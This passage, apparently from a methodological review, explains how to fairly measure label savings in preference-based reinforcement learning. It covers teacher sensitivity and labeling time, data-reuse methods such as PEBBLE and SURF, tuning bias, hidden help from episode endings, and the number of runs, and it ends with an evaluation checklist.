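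People also differ in how well they can tell two options apart. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses an experiment in which people made simple visual comparisons, and finds that some were six times as sensitive as others to the same difference. If the most sensitive person got a particular comparison right 95% of the time, the least sensitive would get it right only 62% of the time under the Bradley-Terry formula. A test with one or two teachers could therefore make a method look much better or worse than it would with a larger group.

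### Counting time instead of labels

The number of labels is only a rough measure of human effort. In the visual experiment, people took 2.2 seconds on average to judge a tie and 1.4 seconds to judge the widest gap. If a method selects near-ties and the baseline mostly selects wide gaps, a threefold saving in labels is only a 1.9-fold saving in time. These exact times may not carry over to judging robot clips, but close calls probably take longer there too.

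Skipped pairs also take the teacher's time, and *DAPPER* points out that earlier query selection methods did not account for how hard a pair is to judge. An experiment should therefore report how many pairs the teacher saw as well as how many the teacher labeled.

Labeling takes much longer for language models. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people each judged 100 items about helpfulness and 100 about harmlessness, and took just under a minute per item on average. At that rate, 1,000 labels take about 16 hours. Asking people to go back over each item and explain their reasoning aloud raised the total to about six minutes per item. A method that needs such explanations would have to use about a sixth as many items to take no more time overall.

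*Beyond Labels* (2026) measures how long crowd workers take to rank a set of words by sentiment or to select one from the set, fits a straight line to time against set size, and looks for the query that gives the most information per second. Developers could do the same for clips of different lengths.

Another option is to give every method the same amount of the teacher's time. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a study in which ten experts tried two interfaces, one for comparing pairs of clips and one for comparing groups. They spent 21 minutes on each, in seven rounds of three minutes. The researchers recorded how many preferences the experts gave, how many mistakes they made, and the agent's true return. Fixing the time automatically accounts for slow questions and skipped pairs.

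Researchers can also ask the teachers how hard the queries are to answer. In *CRED* (2026), each participant answered six queries per task from each of three methods. Participants found the new method's queries easier to judge and less tiring. In the navigation task, the rewards learned from those queries also had the highest median correlation with the intended reward, at 0.78 compared with 0.57 and 0.38 for the other two methods. The study did not measure how many labels the other methods would have needed to match that result.

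### Savings from reusing data

Some methods save labels by getting more out of the labels and experience they already have, rather than by asking better questions. PEBBLE's relabelling of stored experience is the simplest example. If the buffer holds 600,000 steps, a session of 70 new labels on Quadruped updates the rewards for all of them, and the policy can learn from the updated rewards straight away.

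Lee and colleagues tested an off-policy agent with neither relabelling nor pre-training, then with relabelling alone, and then with both. With 1,400 labels on Quadruped and ten runs per version, relabelling brought a large improvement and pre-training added a further one. The test does not show what pre-training would achieve without relabelling. It would probably achieve less, because the stored practice data would keep rewards that have nothing to do with the task.

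Measuring what each component contributes is harder when components depend on each other. Suppose a plain agent scores 40, either of two components alone raises the score to 50, and both together raise it to 80. Removing either component from the full method lowers the score by 30 points, so the two losses add up to 60, although the total gain was only 40. With two components, it is best to run all four versions.

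An ablation can also easily remove two things by accident. When Christiano and colleagues replaced their ensemble with a single reward model, they also had to choose pairs at random, because their selection method relied on disagreement between the ensemble's models. They ran another version that kept the ensemble but chose pairs at random, so comparing the two shows the effect of the ensemble alone.

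#### Pseudo-labels and cropped clips

Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, added two ways of reusing data to PEBBLE. The first makes use of pairs that no teacher has seen:

1. The program draws unlabelled pairs from the replay buffer. It takes ten times as many as the teacher labels, or a hundred times as many if the budget is below 1,000.
2. The reward model predicts which clip the teacher would prefer.
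3. If it is more than 99% confident (99.9% on some tasks), the program treats the prediction as a label, called a pseudo-label.
4. The reward model trains on real labels and pseudo-labels together, with four unlabelled pairs for every labelled one.

A pseudo-label contains no new information about the teacher. It would have little effect if the reward model trained on the same clips, because an answer the model already predicts with 99% confidence gives a gradient of less than 0.01. But the program first crops the clips, and the reward model may be less sure about the shorter versions. The pseudo-label then teaches it to judge the cropped clips the same way as the full ones.

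The second addition is cropping, which applies to real labels too. The program cuts both 60-step clips to the same random length, between 45 and 55 steps, with a separate random starting point for each. One labelled pair can produce 1,441 different cropped pairs, all with the teacher's original answer. Most of these answers will still be right, but a crop can remove the part of a clip that the teacher's answer was based on.

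With 400 simulated labels on a window-opening task, SURF matched an agent trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE was far behind. Park and colleagues put the saving at about sixfold because they took PEBBLE to need 2,500 labels, the number used in the original PEBBLE paper. PEBBLE might have needed fewer, and the two papers may differ in other settings. The comparison at 400 labels is sound, but a reliable label ratio would require running PEBBLE with several different numbers of labels in the same experiment.

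The tests of individual components are more convincing. With 100 labels on Walker and five runs per version, pseudo-labels and cropping each improved PEBBLE, and using both worked best. SURF also beat PEBBLE with 50, 200 and 400 labels, and its advantage was largest with 50 and 100. This makes sense because extra training data is most useful when there are few real labels.

Other experiments show the limits of pseudo-labels. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues tried a different way of learning from unlabelled observations on Atari and found little improvement and less stable training. In the QPA experiments, SURF did worse than PEBBLE on all three robot arm tasks. Li and colleagues found that SURF was often the worst of their four methods on Cheetah with wrong labels. They suggest that SURF magnifies the teacher's mistakes, because a reward model trained on wrong labels will produce more of them.

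### Other explanations for a saving

#### Tuning

Every learning algorithm has settings, such as the size of its training steps, and researchers usually try several and report the best. Suppose ten settings all have a true success rate of 70%, and each gets five runs, with a standard deviation of 20 points between runs. By luck alone, the best of the ten will appear to succeed about 84% of the time on average.

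*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports 1,000 repeats of a tuning experiment on the hill-climbing car, about 96% of which overstated the performance of the best setting. The remedy is to rerun the chosen setting with new seeds. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) warns that it is unfair to report a new method's results on the seeds used to tune it while reporting the baselines' results on new seeds.

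Baselines need tuning as well. *Empirical Design* also describes a standard algorithm that failed on a simple landing task with its default settings but did very well after a little tuning. A new method could easily have outperformed the untuned version without being a real improvement.

Tuning a preference-based method can also use labels that the reported total leaves out. B-Pref tunes every algorithm separately for each task, and SURF uses different confidence thresholds on different tasks. Choosing settings by performance requires the true return, which a developer with a new task does not have. If the developer instead tries five settings with 400 human labels each, the total is 2,000 labels, even if the paper reports 400.

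#### Uncounted help

A method can use fewer labels by using more of another resource, such as simulated experience. Lee and colleagues handled this well by including PEBBLE's unsupervised pre-training steps in all their learning curves.

The feedback total should also include demonstrations and labels from earlier tasks. Ibarz and colleagues plotted performance against total human hours, including time spent on both labeling and expert play. By contrast, Hejna and Sadigh report label budgets for new tasks that leave out the simulated labels used for pretraining on earlier ones.

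The environment can also reveal the goal. If an episode ends whenever a robot falls over, the agent can learn that falling is special without any labels. Christiano and colleagues therefore made all episodes the same length and replaced early endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn. For the same reason, the 2018 Atari system blacked out the on-screen score. A useful check is to train an agent with no labels, as the developers of OPRIDE did.

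#### Too few runs

If two methods are identical, the new one will still have the higher average half the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a 2021 analysis by Agarwal and others, which found that comparing averages from five runs per task on an Atari benchmark gave false positives more than half the time. Several well-known improvements disappeared or reversed once the analysis accounted for uncertainty.

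The number of runs needed depends on how much results vary between runs. If success rates have a standard deviation of 20 points between runs, a 10-point difference between two methods is smaller than its own standard error with five runs each. With about 32 runs each, the difference is twice its standard error. In RUNE's five-run results, a single failed run could explain a whole gain.

More runs on the same task do not show that a result applies elsewhere. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) reviews evidence that the ranking of algorithms changes with their settings, the environment and the length of training. It recommends looking at results for each environment separately, because an average can hide that a method helps on one task and hurts on another.

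### A checklist

| Check | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Budgets | At least three label budgets, with equal environment steps for every method |
| Label ratio | Ratios for more than one target, with the baseline's budget measured in the same experiment |
| Reference | The same reference score for every method |
| Baseline | As much tuning as the new method received |
| Seeds | At least ten new seeds after tuning, with error bars and the number of failed runs |
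| Simulated teachers | At least one that makes more mistakes on close pairs |
| Human teachers | Several people who did not develop the method and cannot see the true reward |
| Human effort | Total minutes, including skipped pairs, demonstrations and labels used for tuning |
| Hidden help | No clues from episode endings or on-screen scores, and a test with no labels |
| Components | A result with each component removed, and all four versions if there are two |
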